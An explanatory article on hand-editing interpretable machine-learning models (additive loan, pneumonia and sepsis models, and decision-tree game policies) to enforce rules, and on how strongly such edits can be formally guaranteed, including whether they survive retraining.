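# Editing interpretable learned rules by hand to enforce behavioral guarantees

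## What does it mean to write a rule into a model, and what counts as a guarantee?

A machine-learning model is a program whose behavior comes from examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Training on past cases produces a set of numbers that determine the model's output for each new case. An edit is a change to these numbers that a person or a program chooses directly, rather than one produced by ordinary training on examples. One reason to edit a model is to enforce a rule, meaning a condition on the model's inputs and what the model must or must not do when that condition holds.

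### One curve in a loan model

Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, gave seven data scientists an editing tool, GAM Changer, and a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay. The team had fitted the model to records from LendingClub, a US online lender. It is an additive model (a generalized additive model, or GAM), which looks up one score per feature of the applicant and adds the scores:

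g(y) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

Each x is a feature such as income, each f is a curve that turns the feature into a score, and β₀ is a constant. The sum is the log odds of repayment, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of repayment to the chance of default. Anyone can plot and read the curves. The software cuts a feature's range into bins with one score per bin, so editing a curve means overwriting a few numbers.

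The curve for debt-to-income ratio rose from 0 to 3 percent, stayed flat up to about 8 percent, and then fell. An applicant with no debt therefore got a lower debt score than an applicant with a little. Two participants selected the stretch from 0 to 3 percent and raised it to the level of the flat part. One of them did not want the model to penalize people for having no debt.

The learned rule was accurate as a description of the records. Five of the seven participants, including the two who changed it, thought the dip made sense, because people without debt often have little experience of borrowing. Another participant was uncomfortable with raising the scores, and one thought it more objective to retrain until the model learned the expected pattern. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract, makes a similar point about a medical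 model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The pattern is not necessarily right or wrong in itself, because that depends on what people want the model for. So the edit enforces the lender's decision about how to treat applicants, which no one could have derived from the data alone. Both participants who raised the curve also work under the Adverse Action Notice Requirement, which obliges lenders to explain their decisions to applicants, and a curve that seems to run the wrong way is hard to explain.

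Suppose the three bins below 3 percent had scores of −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 before the edit, and the flat part is at 0.2. The rule is that any applicant with a ratio below 3 percent must get a debt score of at least 0.2, so the edit changes all three scores to 0.2.

### Trees, networks and the places to put a rule

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of tests. A tree for loans might check whether the debt ratio is below 3 percent, then whether the applicant has ever missed a payment, and so on down to a leaf, which holds the decision. Every applicant ends in exactly one leaf, so a person who overwrites a leaf knows which applicants the change affects. Small trees, additive models and rule sets (lists of if-then statements) are readable because a person can follow the whole decision procedure.

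A neural network is also a calculation with adjustable numbers, but there are too many of them, too entangled, for anyone to follow. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts with a tiny one that computes max(0, 2x + 1). Real networks stack such steps in layers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as

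zᵢ = σᵢ(Wᵢ zᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

where Wᵢ and bᵢ hold the weights (the b part also goes by the name of biases), σᵢ is a simple function such as "replace negative numbers with zero", and zᵢ is the layer's list of activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are intermediate results and differ for every input. In the loan model one number controls one short stretch of one curve, whereas a single weight in a network can affect the output for an enormous range of inputs. Overwriting it by hand invites side effects, meaning changes in behavior outside the cases that the editor had in view.

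Training usually sets the weights by gradient descent, which calculates how the error on some examples would change with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Fine-tuning continues this on an already trained network with a new and usually smaller set of examples. It takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, but Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that the network may forget what it learned from the larger original set. Reinforcement learning works without example answers. An agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its policy, which maps the state it observes to an action, to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. Any of these counts as further training if it comes after an edit.

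A rule can go into four places:

- In a readable model, a person overwrites a score, a leaf or a condition.
- In a network's weights, a person or an algorithm changes some of the numbers, for instance by setting to zero the ones that carry an unwanted skill.
- In the activations, software adds, amplifies or removes a direction (a steering vector) while the network runs.
- Around the model, a fixed component inspects each output and replaces any that breaks the rule, leaving the model itself alone.

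Editing a model's activations can overlap with editing its weights. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) defines steering as adding a constant vector to a layer's biases. This shifts the layer's neurons by the same amount on every input, and it is formally a weight change.

People have edited programs' rules by hand since at least the 1970s, when expert systems imitated the decisions of specialists. MYCIN, a medical program that a Stanford group began in 1972, ran on if–then rules from experts, and a companion program, TEIRESIAS, helped the experts add and modify them. Later programs learned rules from data, and people first noticed the asthma pattern in the 1990s by reading such rules. Attempts to make equally deliberate corrections inside neural networks came later still. One is provable repair, which computes a weight change that is certain to make the network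 meet a specification on chosen inputs.

### A guarantee, stated formally

Let f be the model, R a region of inputs, and S the specification, which is the rule stated precisely enough that anyone can check a single output against it. Formally, S is the set of acceptable input–output pairs. The model meets the specification on R when

for every x in R, (x, f(x)) is in S.

A guarantee is a reason to hold that this statement is true for all of R, not only for the inputs somebody tried. Albarghouthi splits the statement into a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. An input that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition is a counterexample. His smallest example is a program that adds 1 to its input, with the claim that any input up to 0.1 gives an output of at most 1. The input 0.1 is a counterexample because it gives 1.1. A more serious example is a collision-avoidance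 network for aircraft, which scores each possible maneuver and picks the one with the lowest score. The score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 if the other aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft is fast.

For the loan model, R contains every applicant with a debt ratio below 3 percent, whatever their income or history. f(x) includes the separate feature scores because the lender has to explain them. S then requires a debt score of at least 0.2.

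This requirement is weak. It doesn't guarantee that a debt-free applicant gets the loan, or even that inexperience with credit stops counting against them, so a lender who cares about the final decision needs a specification that covers it. One of the two participants who raised the curve expected other features, such as the number of open accounts, to pick up the same information. Some additive models also contain terms for pairs of features, and a debt-and-income term could bring the dip back.

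Albarghouthi thinks that writing the specification is harder than verifying it, and for many safety rules that is probably right. Uddin and colleagues concede that their proofs only work for skills whose presence a computer can decide, such as adding two numbers, and that real harmful capabilities may have no such test. Rules about consequences, such as "never injure a patient", are also difficult because they depend on what happens after the output, unlike "never recommend a dose above this limit", which concerns only inputs and outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a safety guarantee relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings, and the proof covers only what that model includes.

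### Four strengths of evidence

The strongest guarantee is a rule that is true by construction, as in the edited loan model. Its debt score depends only on the debt ratio, and three bins cover the whole of R, so checking three numbers is enough to verify the rule for every possible applicant. A fixed component that overrides forbidden outputs gives an equally strong guarantee, provided it has no bugs and no output can bypass it. The network inside may still compute forbidden outputs, in which case the guarantee holds only for the combined system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) allows for such partial coverage, with guarantees for some modules of a system and not others.

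A network can't be verified by reading it, so a solver has to prove that the rule holds over the region. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes the usual query, which consists of a network, a set of inputs, and a set of bad outputs. The solver looks for an input in the set that produces a bad output. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the rule holds on the whole region, and a machine-checked proof of this for one fixed model is a certificate. Liu and colleagues call a method sound if it reports that a property holds only when it does. Many sound methods use approximation to run faster, and as a result they sometimes fail to confirm a property that is true.

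An annual public competition shows the state of the art in this kind of proof. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that tools earned 10 points for a correct verdict, whether proof or counterexample, and lost 150 for a wrong one. They still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

A proof on listed points is much weaker, because R shrinks to a finite list. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the difference with images of handwritten digits in fog. A specification on points might require the right label for a clear image and its foggy version. A specification on a region can require the right label for every image on the line between them, which includes infinitely many intermediate amounts of fog. Checking a list only requires running the model on each entry. The hard part is finding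 weights that pass. Even then, the proof doesn't cover an image that differs from a listed one by a single pixel.

The last method is testing on samples, which means running the model on a collection of inputs and counting the failures. Liu and colleagues point out that the input space is effectively infinite, so no collection can cover it. Good results can support an estimate of the failure rate only if future inputs resemble the sample, and even then they are not a guarantee in the sense defined above.

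Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a finer scale, from 0 to 10. Ad-hoc testing is at level 1, and automated searches for failures are at levels 4 and 5. Level 9, which includes formal proof, requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. They regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong. The edited loan curve arguably belongs at level 10, though it is a very small rule. A proof on listed points has no obvious place on the scale, because it is valid but covers almost none of the inputs.

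### Holding now and holding after training

A certificate, or a reading of three numbers, applies only to one fixed model, but lenders retrain their models as new repayment records come in. The edited loan model meets the rule now, but later training could produce one that doesn't.

Suppose first that the lender refits the model from scratch. The edit changed the curve but not the loan records, so refitting on those records with the same procedure and settings gives −0.3, −0.1 and 0.1 again.

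Suppose the lender keeps the edited model and takes one step of gradient descent on fresh loans to applicants in the lowest bin. The edited model predicts that 90 percent of them will repay, say, and 85 percent do. Under the standard error measure for yes-or-no predictions, the average error changes with the bin's score at a rate of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A step of size α therefore moves the score from 0.2 to 0.2 − 0.05α, which is below 0.2 for any positive α, so even a tiny step on accurate data breaks the rule. If 95 percent had repaid, the same step would have raised the score and the rule would have survived. But the original model had the dip because the records supported it, so training on more of the same data will gradually undo the edit.

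*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) answers both questions with definitions. Let O be a set of forbidden input–output pairs, and let f_θ be a model with weights θ. The model is O-aligned if f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O. Given a dataset V, it is V-robust O-aligned if it remains O-aligned after a single gradient step on V, for every step size from zero upward. A step of size zero changes nothing, so every V-robust O-aligned model is also O-aligned. But the paper proves, under mild conditions, that for any non-empty O and V a model can be O-aligned without being V-robust O-aligned.

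That definition fixes the dataset and allows one step. Requiring a rule to survive all later training is much stricter. With no limits on that training, almost no rule would survive, since enough contrary examples can teach a trainable model the opposite. A claim about persistence, meaning how far an edit's effect survives further training, must therefore specify which updates it covers.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) restricts the update procedure rather than the data. It calls a procedure safe if, for every dataset, the updated model's average penalty on the original task stays at or below a limit δ. The method certifies a region of weight settings around the current one and moves any proposed update that lands outside the region to the nearest point inside. An easy equivalent for the loan curve is to raise any of the three scores that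 has dropped below 0.2 back to 0.2 after each training step.

Their property is weaker than a rule in one respect, because it is an average. In their experiments the penalty is the error rate on a task, and a low error rate still allows failures on individual inputs, which a rule that holds "for every x in R" does not. A procedure that never changes the model also meets the definition, so the practical value depends on how much the model can still learn within the certified region. The guarantee covers only updates that go through the correction step. If a colleague refits the loan model next year without that step, the dip can come back.

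## How do people correct the rules of a model they can read?

The two data scientists raised the low end of the debt curve with only a few clicks in GAM Changer, a browser-based tool that shows an additive model one curve at a time. The user selects part of a curve and picks one of several toolbar options for overwriting its scores.

Many of the models that people edit this way contain a little more than one curve per feature:

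g(y) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The second sum consists of interaction terms. Each one scores a combination of two features, such as age and cancer, and a person can read it as a colored grid. When the outcome is yes or no, g(y) is again the log odds.

### The editing tools

Wang and colleagues built four main kinds of edit into the program:

- Deleting sets the selected scores to zero.
- Aligning flattens a stretch, giving every bin the score of the leftmost bin, the rightmost bin, or the average.
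- Interpolating replaces the selected scores with a straight line from the first to the last.
- The monotonicity tool makes the scores only rise, or only fall, with the smallest possible change.

Zero is a sensible value for a deleted term because the training software centers the curves. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the software subtracts each term's average over the training cases and adds it to β₀. Zero is therefore the feature's average score, and deleting the term leaves the average total unchanged.

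The monotonicity tool uses isotonic regression. Suppose the selected bins have scores s₁, s₂, … and contain n₁, n₂, … cases. The tool looks for new scores t₁ ≤ t₂ ≤ … that make

Σ nᵢ (tᵢ − sᵢ)²

as small as possible. Take three bins with scores of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 that hold 100, 30 and 10 cases. The fall from 0.4 to 0.2 breaks the rule, so the tool gives both bins their weighted average, (30 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.2) / 40 = 0.35. The first bin keeps its 0.1. Of the two that change, the fuller bin moves by 0.05 and the emptier one by 0.15, so the curve stays closest to the original where there is most data.

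Anyone can verify the result by reading the scores from left to right. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from the same team, notes that regulations may require this property of financial models. But the tool fixes only the curve the user selected, and an interaction term could bring back the fall, as with the debt ratio.

### The pneumonia model

The best-known reason for wanting such tools comes from a project of the mid-1990s. Its aim was to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the best predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is an additive model whose curves are all straight lines. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, so 0.5 is guessing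 and 1 is perfect.)

Another program in the project learned the if–then rules showing that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk of death. These patients did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

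The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the neural network, for instance by retraining it without the asthma feature, but they abandoned the network because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective. They used logistic regression instead, in which a person can set the weight on asthma to zero or make it positive.

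Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86 percent of whom had died. The model had 46 features and ten interaction terms. Its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The team suspected that the latter two patterns had the same cause as the asthma pattern. According to the AAAS abstract, the 1990s network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, but nobody noticed because the rule-learning program hadn't produced a rule about it.

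Wang and colleagues then edited the model on a video call between a physician and three researchers, checking the effects of their edits on a random sample of 5,000 training patients. They started with age, where the predicted risk rose through old age and then dropped sharply after 100, to about the level of a patient 30 years younger. Caruana and colleagues had suspected mild overfitting, since the data contain very few people that old, though they also mentioned that some people may have genes that help them survive. The physicians feared depriving very old patients of care without solid evidence that they were at lower risk, so the team flattened the curve at the level of slightly younger patients.

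The edit lowered accuracy on the sample by 0.0004, which is two patients in 5,000. But it affected only 28 people, and two of them, or 7 percent, now got a wrong prediction of death. Overall accuracy barely changes when an edit affects so few people, so the tool also calculates accuracy for the selected range alone. It also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, who live longer on average. According to the 2021 paper, the random forest had learned the same drop after 100, but the drop is harder to detect there.

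The second edit dealt with a 4.89 percent jump in the predicted chance of dying between the ages of 86 and 87. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artifact. Caruana (2022) writes in lecture slides that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects. In either case, patients just below the jump could miss care they need. The team replaced the jump with a straight line from 81 to 87.

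Finally, they deleted the effect of asthma. According to the slides, the unedited model is the right one for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen under existing care.

### What deleting a term guarantees

To see what the deletion does, take a baseline risk of about 10 percent, as in the pneumonia data. This corresponds to a score of about −2.2 in log odds. A total score s converts to a probability by

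p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose a model adds −0.45 to a patient's score if the patient has asthma and 0.05 if not. (These numbers are invented, and they average to zero if one patient in ten has asthma.) Two patients differ only in whether they have asthma, and their other features add 0.8 to each score.

| Model | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.85, or 13.6% | −1.35, or 20.6% |
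| Asthma term deleted | −1.40, or 19.8% | −1.40, or 19.8% |

If the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 15 percent, it sends the patient with asthma home when it uses the original model and admits both patients when it uses the edited one.

The equality breaks if the model also has an interaction term for asthma and age. Say this term adds −0.30 for the patient with asthma and 0.03 for the other. If the editor deletes only the asthma curve, the scores are −1.70 and −1.37, which gives risks of 15.4 and 20.3 percent. In general, the difference between two such patients is

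[f_a(1) − f_a(0)] + Σⱼ [f_aj(1, xⱼ) − f_aj(0, xⱼ)]

where f_a is the asthma curve and f_aj is its interaction with feature j. Once every one of these terms is zero, the difference is zero whatever the values of the other features. The rule "two patients who differ only in asthma get the same score" then holds by construction for every possible pair. None of the five interaction terms that Caruana and colleagues plot involves asthma, but an editor would have to check all ten.

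This is a strong guarantee of a narrow rule. Real patients rarely differ only in asthma. The pneumonia data also record wheezing, chronic lung disease and the number of other diseases, and a patient with asthma is likely to differ from other people on several of these. If chronic lung disease still scores −0.2 and people with asthma have that entry more often, they will on average continue to get lower scores than they should. So the deletion doesn't ensure that the model treats people with asthma fairly as a group. An editor who wants that has to look at the correlated terms too, and has to decide which of them describe the illness and which describe the care. (Refitting the model without the asthma feature could make matters worse, since the remaining curves can then absorb its effect.)

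Deleting the asthma term also doesn't make the prediction correct. It gives people with asthma a score of zero, which treats them as average, but Caruana and colleagues think they are at much higher risk than others if they stay out of hospital. They suggest that an expert could redraw the term with a positive score. It is hard to say how high that score should be, because the records mostly show what happens to such patients under intensive care. Wang and colleagues chose zero as the conservative option and wanted further experiments before raising it.

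### Choosing which mistakes to make

The second medical model in Wang and colleagues' paper predicts whether a child in hospital should receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A physician on the team trained it on the records of 26,564 children, and its AUC was 0.865. Its features were seven measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, and 83 keywords from the description of the child's complaint.

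Several curves had bumps without a physiological explanation. The risk peaked at a body temperature of 96°F, although 95°F is no safer, so the physician interpolated across the peak. The risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened that dip and used the monotonicity tool on several smaller ones just above it. The physician said it would be "a catastrophe" if a child died because a measurement fell into a dip and the model raised no alarm.

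Correcting the blood pressure curve required a more explicit value judgment. The curve plots risk against the difference between a child's blood pressure and the normal pressure for that age. Risk peaked at 15 points below normal and then declined for even lower readings. Only 19 of the 5,000 children in the sample were more than 20 points below normal, and most of those readings were probably errors. The physician still raised all scores below −15 to the level of the peak, accepting that the model might now raise false alarms over faulty measurements. Risk also jumped suddenly at very high readings, which were also likely to be errors, but the physician left that part of the curve unchanged because missing a case of sepsis is worse than raising a false alarm.

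That policy suits sepsis, but Wang and colleagues would edit a model for prostate cancer screening in the opposite direction, because false positives are more dangerous there. Both sets of edits could be described as "correcting the model with medical knowledge", but they differ in which mistakes people would rather accept.

The physician used the monotonicity tool to remove the learned curve's fluctuations, which left its plateau mostly intact. Replacing the curve with a tidier straight line between 7 and 40 breaths per minute above normal would have erased that plateau, which covers many children with asthma or bronchiolitis. These children breathe fast but rarely need treatment for sepsis.

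### Why lenders edit, and who objects

All seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on the loan model had seen counterintuitive patterns in their own work, and most already had ways of removing them. One had built software that automatically smooths curves and enforces monotonicity, and reported that this improved accuracy in deployment. Another removed features after talking to domain experts. Lenders face pressure partly because the law requires them to explain their decisions, and one participant wanted a model that staff could explain when applicants call. At this participant's company, a legal compliance team inspects the model's behavior and decides which features stay. The participant also liked to delete the scores for missing entries so that a blank field would neither help nor hurt an applicant.

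The participant who considered retraining more objective usually trained several models with different settings and kept one that was accurate and had the expected trends. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) formalizes this practice. It defines the set of all additive models whose loss, a measure of error plus a penalty for complexity, is at most a limit θ. If the set contains a model that obeys the rule, a lender can adopt it with almost no increase in loss. If it contains none, the rule conflicts with the data, and somebody has to decide whether the rule is worth the extra error. This method doesn't seem clearly more objective than editing, since a person still picks the model for having the right shape, but it does limit the loss.

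A third lender found the tool useful for fixing obvious errors but worried about other edits, because anyone in charge of a model could "just add whatever relationship they want." Wang and colleagues' tool keeps a history of all edits, lets users record a reason for each, and makes them confirm every edit before saving. They concede that these safeguards cannot stop a user from adding a harmful bias or deliberately manipulating predictions. The study is also small, and its volunteers came from the online forum of a software library for additive models, so they probably liked such models already.

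### Do experts' edits make a model better?

These edits are hard to judge by accuracy on past records. The asthma edit deliberately departs from the records, so a small loss of accuracy may only mean that the edit worked. Wang and colleagues treat accuracy as secondary and planned to follow the edited sepsis model in a large hospital. The studies from 2025 and 2026 still rely on past records, and their results differ.

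Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) report a clear loss in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. Their additive model predicts where an earthquake will make wet ground slide sideways, using data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. The original model predicted a lower risk at sites with very shallow groundwater, which contradicts the physics. It learned this from only 21 training sites with groundwater less than 0.7 meters down, and the ground had moved at just two of them.

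The team marked the parts of each curve that they trusted and fitted a smooth, monotone curve through them. They drew a step by hand for distance to the nearest river. They also edited three interaction grids, replacing the cells that deviated most from what the new curves implied. Accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.75 and AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected the predictions for 56 test sites but made 109 correct ones wrong. Most of the new mistakes were false alarms, which rose from 6.9 to 12.2 percent of test sites, while missed cases hardly changed.

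One site 90 meters from a river shook hard, but its ground stayed in place. The original model predicted this correctly, giving the combination of distance and shaking a score of −3.7. The edit changed that score to +3.2, which made the prediction wrong. Hsiao and colleagues still argue that the edited model's reasoning is sounder, and that the original was right for the wrong reason, probably because the data lack a feature such as soil type.

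This defense is weaker than it would be for asthma. The pneumonia records are misleading because doctors intervened, but in Christchurch nobody intervened to affect whether the ground moved. If soil type explains why those sites held firm, the odd-looking scores were a proxy for soil type, and the edit removed useful information. The edited model might do better in another region, where shallow groundwater goes with different soil, but the test couldn't show this because all the sites came from the same earthquake. *Editable XAI* (2026) found a similar trade-off, in which edited rules matched written guidelines more closely but reached 59.8 percent accuracy on the original data, against 78.9 percent for unedited ones.

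Removing suspicious rules has worked better than redrawing them. In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) edited a model of 46 learned rules that predicts when a child in intensive care can come off a ventilator. Each rule picks out a group of patients. The team asked 25 clinicians whether each group had a better or worse chance than average, then compared the clinicians' ranking of the groups with the ranking from patient records. Differences between the rankings counted for more when the clinicians were unanimous. The team then removed the most disputed rules and refitted the weights of the others.

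Removing the three most disputed rules raised AUC at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799. At the hospital that supplied the training data, AUC fell from 0.817 to 0.814, a difference that could be chance. Removing seven or more rules made results at the training hospital clearly worse. These results are consistent with some learned rules reflecting the quirks of one hospital and clinicians being able to spot a few of them. But the gain is tiny, and Digitale and colleagues doubt that it matters clinically.

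In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review 389 rules for an early-warning system in intensive care. After the review and a round of retraining, 180 rules remained. The F1 score, which combines the share of events caught with the share of alarms that are correct, rose from 0.52 to 0.56, but it isn't clear how much of the gain is due to the clinicians because the review and retraining happened together. The final system raises few alarms, and more than 70 percent of them are correct, but in the external data it caught only 1,045 of 2,529 events, typically 20 minutes ahead. The team thinks this may reflect caution in the experts' rules, whereas the sepsis physician's caution led to more alarms.

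In a study by Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022), two physicians and a developer spent four hours reviewing the 85 terms of an additive model that predicts readmission to intensive care within three days. They removed 18 terms. Five of these depended on a blood-clotting test that the hospital had started to measure differently in 2019, a problem no one had raised before. The removals increased AUC from 0.646 to 0.680. But they included all five interaction terms, and a version built without interaction terms already scored 0.681, so most of the other removals made little difference by this measure.

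The same review supports the objection that experts may write their own errors into a model. Team members tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and they were more inclined to trust curves that were hard to interpret. Most curves looked at least a little problematic, and Hegselmann and colleagues expect that another team would have set a different threshold for which were acceptable.

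Digitale and colleagues also found a probable mistake in the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians disagreed most with the rule for children who had typically been on the ventilator for only 12 hours. None of these children came off successfully in the training data, yet the clinicians rated their chances among the best of all 46 groups. They may have taken "12 hours" to mean that staff already considered the child ready. The rule still deserved suspicion, because 40 percent of such cases at the second hospital were successes. Averaging ratings from many clinicians reduces individual errors, but it can't remove a bias they share.

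Some editors may also misread the model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested how well 25 people understood two kinds of model. The 13 who rated themselves advanced or expert in data analysis answered 30.8 percent of the questions correctly for an additive model with interaction terms, compared with 65.4 percent for the paper's own alternative. The order of the questions wasn't balanced, so the comparison is weak, but the low score suggests that editing interaction terms by eye is risky.

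Log odds are another likely source of mistakes. Adding 0.5 to a log-odds score raises a risk of 50 percent to 62 percent, but a risk of 10 percent to only about 15 percent. *IDEA* (2026) gives a language model a readable decision model built on named yes-or-no factors, and lets experts set a factor's influence in percentage points, which are easier to judge than coefficients. The framework measures this influence by switching the factor from 0 to 1 under every combination of the other factors and averaging the change in probability. An expert can then ask for a factor to count for ten points, but this fixes only the average, and the factor may count for much more or much less in a particular case.

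## Can an agent's decision tree be edited and then proved safe?

A risk model makes one prediction per patient, whereas an agent acts repeatedly, and each action helps determine the state it faces next. The agent's rules form its policy, which reinforcement learning usually produces as a neural network that nobody can read. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) gives an everyday reason for wanting a readable policy. If the owner of a household robot goes on a diet, changing one rule in the robot's settings would be faster than waiting for the robot to learn the new habit.

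The method grows a decision tree during reinforcement learning and adds a branch only if the expected increase in reward is large enough. Most other methods train a neural network first and then copy its behavior into a tree.

### Copying a network into a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a copying method called VIPER, which works as follows:

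1. Run the trained network and record the states it visits.
2. Label each state with the action the network takes there.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the state.
4. Run the tree, record the states it visits, label these with the network's actions too, and add them to the data.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data, repeat the last two steps a set number of times, and keep the best tree.

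Step 4 is necessary because the tree copies the network imperfectly. A small mistake can take the tree into states the network never reaches, and records of the network's own play contain no examples of how to recover from those states.

VIPER also gives each state s a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the agent takes action a now and follows the network afterwards, and V(s) is the total if it follows the network now as well. The weight is therefore the most reward the agent can lose by taking one wrong action in that state. In Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, it hardly matters what a paddle does while the ball is far away, so the tree doesn't need branches for those states. A VIPER tree with 769 nodes (tests and leaves together) got a perfect score, while a tree built without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do the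 same.

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes INTERPRETER, which uses nearly the same loop but is designed to produce trees small enough to edit. Each test in a VIPER tree compares one feature with a threshold, while INTERPRETER can also test the difference between two features, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's. Without such tests, a tree can only approximate "the paddle is below the ball" with a staircase of single-feature tests, and on Atari games trees of that kind never came close to matching the networks' performance. INTERPRETER also discards features that never change, limits the number of leaves, and prints the tree as a Python program of if–else statements.

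Programs with 64 nodes matched or beat their networks on six of eight Atari games, but the method failed on two simulated walking and hopping robots. The weights did not affect performance in the original Atari version of Pong, perhaps because tests on differences already keep the trees small.

### Why a tree is easy to check

One of INTERPRETER's programs for Pong has only six tests. One path through it amounts to this rule:

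if Player.y − Ball.y > −0.59 and Ball.x ≤ 0.05 and Enemy.y ≤ 0.25, then LEFT

The three inequalities define a region containing exactly the states that reach this leaf. In all of those states the action is LEFT, which moves the paddle down. The whole tree is a list of such regions, each with a fixed action.

Suppose a rule forbids some action whenever a condition C holds. A program can check each leaf that outputs this action to see whether its region overlaps with C. If C also consists of linear inequalities, each check is a small linear problem that standard software solves quickly, and there are no more checks than leaves. If no region overlaps, the rule holds for every state. If one does, its leaf needs editing for the states in the overlap.

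Neural networks have no such list. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), verifying them exactly can take exponentially many solver calls in the worst case. Bastani and colleagues compared a 769-node tree with a neural policy by calculating how far a Pong state could shift before the action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For the neural policy, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, caution that such timings also compare two different pieces of software. Still, the gap is large, as one would expect from the two models' structures.

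### Two edits to game-playing programs

The Pong rule above is flawed. It moves the paddle according to the opponent's height because, in the training games, this was 99.9 percent correlated with the ball's height. Many policies that learned this shortcut do badly in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced Enemy.y with Ball.y in the program. The edited version played as well as before in the original game, and its performance did not drop in the modified one. Earlier work dealt with the same flaw by hiding the opponent and retraining the network.

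After the edit, no test in the program uses the opponent's position, so that position cannot directly affect the action. Similarly, deleting every asthma term guarantees equal scores for two patients who differ only in asthma. The program still plays well in tests, but the edit does not guarantee this.

The other edit was to Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, fights sharks and picks up divers. The manual says the goal is to retrieve as many divers as possible, but the game gives the agent points for killing enemies and none for each diver it saves. As a result, neither the network nor the extracted program learned to bring divers to the surface. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of a 32-node program:

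if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"

The share of cases in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent.

The team also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods, including on how easily they could correct each one. INTERPRETER's program got the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. But the team told participants they didn't have to read the policies carefully, and didn't ask them to find a fault or make an edit. The ratings therefore measure how understandable and editable the programs look to specialists, which may differ from how well people can edit them.

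### Guaranteeing an action and guaranteeing an outcome

The line in Seaquest guarantees an action. Let π be the edited program. Then

for every state s with diver_0.x > 0, π(s) = UP.

Anyone can verify this by reading the first line. The program runs from the top and stops as soon as it returns an action, so no later line can override it.

What people want is an outcome, namely that the diver gets to the surface. Let f describe how the game responds, so that the next state is f(s, a), and let G be the set of states in which the diver is safe. The outcome rule is

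for every start state s₀, there is a step t ≤ n with s_t in G.

The edit sets π in the relevant states but doesn't control f, so a shark may still be in the submarine's way. Almost all the actions in the original program include firing, but while the new line applies, the submarine only moves up, without shooting or dodging. Kohler and colleagues also used a version of the game that sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so the submarine may do something else when the program returns UP. The 98.5 percent is an estimate from test runs, and the other 1.5 percent are counterexamples to the outcome rule, so the rule can't be proved for this program.

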